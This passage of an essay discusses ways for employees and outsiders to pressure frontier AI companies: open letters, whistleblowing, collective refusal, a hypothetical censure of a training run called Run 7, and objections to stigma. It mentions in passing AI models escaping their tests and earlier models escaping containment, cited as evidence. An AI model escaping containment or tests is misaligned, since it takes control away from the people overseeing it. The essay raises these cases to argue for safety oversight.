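Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the danger of extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. People who agree with them are unlikely to sign a statement that treats superintelligence as imminent. They might still sign one against recklessness, since Newport thinks that trying to build superintelligence can cause harm.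 For example, a statement about models escaping from their tests would not require signatories to agree on what future models could do.

### What employees can do

The condition that superintelligence work meets best is that the target depends on people who might sign. Employees have become much more willing to speak in public. In June 2024 only thirteen people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn" about dangers without retaliation. Most were former OpenAI staff, and the four who still worked there stayed anonymous. ABC7 Chicago reported that they wanted companies to stop using agreements that could take away former employees' shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI had already released its former employees from those agreements after an outcry on social media, so here too the target gave way before the letter came out.

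Two years later, more than a thousand employees signed the letter on pacing AI, most under their own names. Others besides Coxon have left frontier developers over safety, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024 and Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma in 2026. Dnews' *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας της OpenAI* describes the departure of David Robinson, who was responsible for OpenAI's safety reports and called its culture broken.

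Researchers who resign separately warn the public, but a company can replace them one at a time, so a collective refusal would be harder for it to handle. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that a dozen top researchers could make a company negotiate by threatening to leave together, because each is worth tens of millions of dollars and almost impossible to replace. US law protects even two employees who act together over working conditions. Strikers lose that protection against dismissal if the safety issue they raise is unrelated to their working conditions, but the essay suggests that many safety issues do affect them. For instance, self-improving AI would automate the researchers' own jobs. Employee groups at rival companies could also agree to refuse the same work, and they would face less scrutiny under competition law than their employers would.

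Staff pressure has changed a company's plans before. Zhang and colleagues recall that in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military video. Google then decided not to renew the contract, but the Pentagon's project continued with other contractors.

People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Alex Turner is the only person NDTV names as leaving Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, which NDTV says permitted "killer drones". Going by the 2019 figures, almost a third of researchers would have resigned or threatened to resign over work on such weapons. Some may have protested privately, and others may have read the contract differently.

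Employees with evidence also risk losing their jobs if they share it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of passing confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information. It did not disclose the information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three were warning the public about a danger or breaking a reasonable rule. Either way, other employees have learned of the risk.

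### A censure of one training run

In a hypothetical case, Company A has begun a training run, Run 7, meant to produce a model that can do AI research without supervision. A petition or open letter condemning the run might contain these elements.

| Element | Draft |
|---|---|
| Addressee | Company A's chief executive and board |
| Prohibited act | Continuing Run 7 before outside evaluators agree that the company can contain the model and shut it down |
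| Evidence | The run's purpose and size, and escapes by the company's earlier models |
| Demand | Suspend the run and let the evaluators in |
| Pledge | Staff will not work on Run 7, and outsiders will not collaborate with Company A, until it complies |
| Means of checking | Evaluators inside the company inspect its computing records and publish what they find |

The chief executive is a sound choice of addressee, since he or she can stop the run without asking anyone outside the company. The demand is also modest. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one, so a suspension would delay the work without destroying it. Company A could use the idle chips to serve customers, but it would still lose ground to any rival that kept training.

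The prohibited act holds up better than "building superintelligence" would, because everybody can identify Run 7. The company could get round it by calling the next attempt Run 8 or by describing the model as a coding assistant. The signatories might therefore set a limit on computing as well. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

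where tokens are the fragments of text that the model reads. A model with one trillion parameters, all in use for every token, and 50 trillion tokens of text would need about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of this kind, 10²⁵ operations, to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Such a limit is easy to state, but it measures size rather than danger, and better methods can produce a more capable model with less computing.

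The evidence is the weakest element. Escapes by earlier models show that Company A has failed to contain its systems, but they do not prove that it would lose control of the next one. The best evidence about Run 7 would come from employees, who might break their contracts by providing it. Bowyer's team could test the claim behind the mugshot paper on a few thousand photographs, but nobody outside Company A can run a comparable test on a model that is still in training.

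The pledge could work if enough of the right people signed. Suppose 300 people work on Run 7. They could give their names to a trusted outsider, who would publish nothing until 100 had signed, so that nobody had to go first. A commenter on *Selling out to AI companies is bad* similarly suggests that people who join a frontier developer could individually and publicly commit to red lines that would make them leave. Deciding in advance helps because salary, friends and prestige can shift a person's judgement later.

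The pledge would become less effective as AI took over more of the research, because a company whose models could do the strikers' work would not need to negotiate with them. Run 7 is supposed to produce such a model, so refusing during the run would be much more effective than refusing afterward.

Checking the result is feasible but requires access. If Company A used 100,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, Run 7 would take

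3 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 million seconds

or about 87 days. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, and outsiders could estimate its power use. They could not easily tell whether the chips were training Run 7 or answering customers' questions, so the evaluators would need to see the records. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to accept outside evaluators, although that promise may not allow them to publish what they find. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* warns that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years, because the necessary equipment would become too small to notice.

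This censure would be most effective against a company that already had cautious employees and had agreed to admit evaluators. A company without such employees or such an agreement could ignore the pledge and refuse the checks.

### Objections to stigma

The draft therefore faces an old objection. Grace, citing the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the worry that criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies and let reckless ones win the race. One of her replies is that a careful company can help more by making AI safer than by winning. In one of her models, an opponent races and puts no effort into safety, but still gets half the benefit of the other side's safety work. The careful side does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first. This result depends on the racing company using safety research it did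 not do and, as Grace says, on the numbers in the model. She concludes only that racing is not obviously right.

Stigma might also drive the work into secrecy. The fear is reasonable, since He Jiankui hid his experiment from people who would have objected. But a hidden project cannot recruit openly, its staff get no public credit, and it has to conceal large data centres for as long as training needs them. A small team looking for better algorithms would be harder to detect. Frontier developers already keep much of their research confidential, so stigma might reduce openness less than it would in academic biology. It could still make employees more reluctant to admit problems to outsiders, which would be a serious loss if outsiders had no other way to learn about escapes and other failures.

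Stigma might also drive out the most cautious people first. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them cautious, and stigma makes 200 of the cautious ones resign. The company shrinks by a fifth, and the share of cautious researchers falls from 30% to 12.5%. If it then hires 200 people who do not mind the stigma, it returns to full size with only 10% cautious staff, so the stigma would have made it more reckless without slowing it down.

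Supporters can answer that good replacements are scarce and that cautious employees have not obviously controlled their employers so far. In *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working*, Miller says that well-meaning people have been joining AI companies for years, while capabilities have advanced faster than safety. The objection is strongest against stigmatizing everyone who works for a frontier developer. A pledge to stay but refuse a particular project avoids much of it, because cautious employees remain in the company and can see what it does next.

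The people who replied to Miller also disagreed about whom to condemn. He wanted researchers to call those who build AGI evil, arguing that people judge other people rather than abstract forces, and to offer them a way back if they left and spoke out. One commenter preferred to call the work evil, because condemning the person closes off communication and makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller hoped to influence, doubted that the tactic would work and said that comparisons with Nazis in the discussion made him less willing to talk to those who made them. This is one person's reaction, but it suggests that harsh condemnation could put off the employees whose cooperation the proposal needs most. The mirror-life scientists had an easier task, because they asked colleagues not to start something and did not have to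 call anyone evil.

A stigmatised industry can still prosper. Tobacco and gambling companies have little trouble hiring people or making money, although many investors avoid them. AI companies may be more vulnerable to stigma because they compete for a small number of researchers who care what their peers think of them. But they can pay those researchers far more than a tobacco company pays its staff, and researchers who feel ashamed can tell themselves they are there to make the technology safer.
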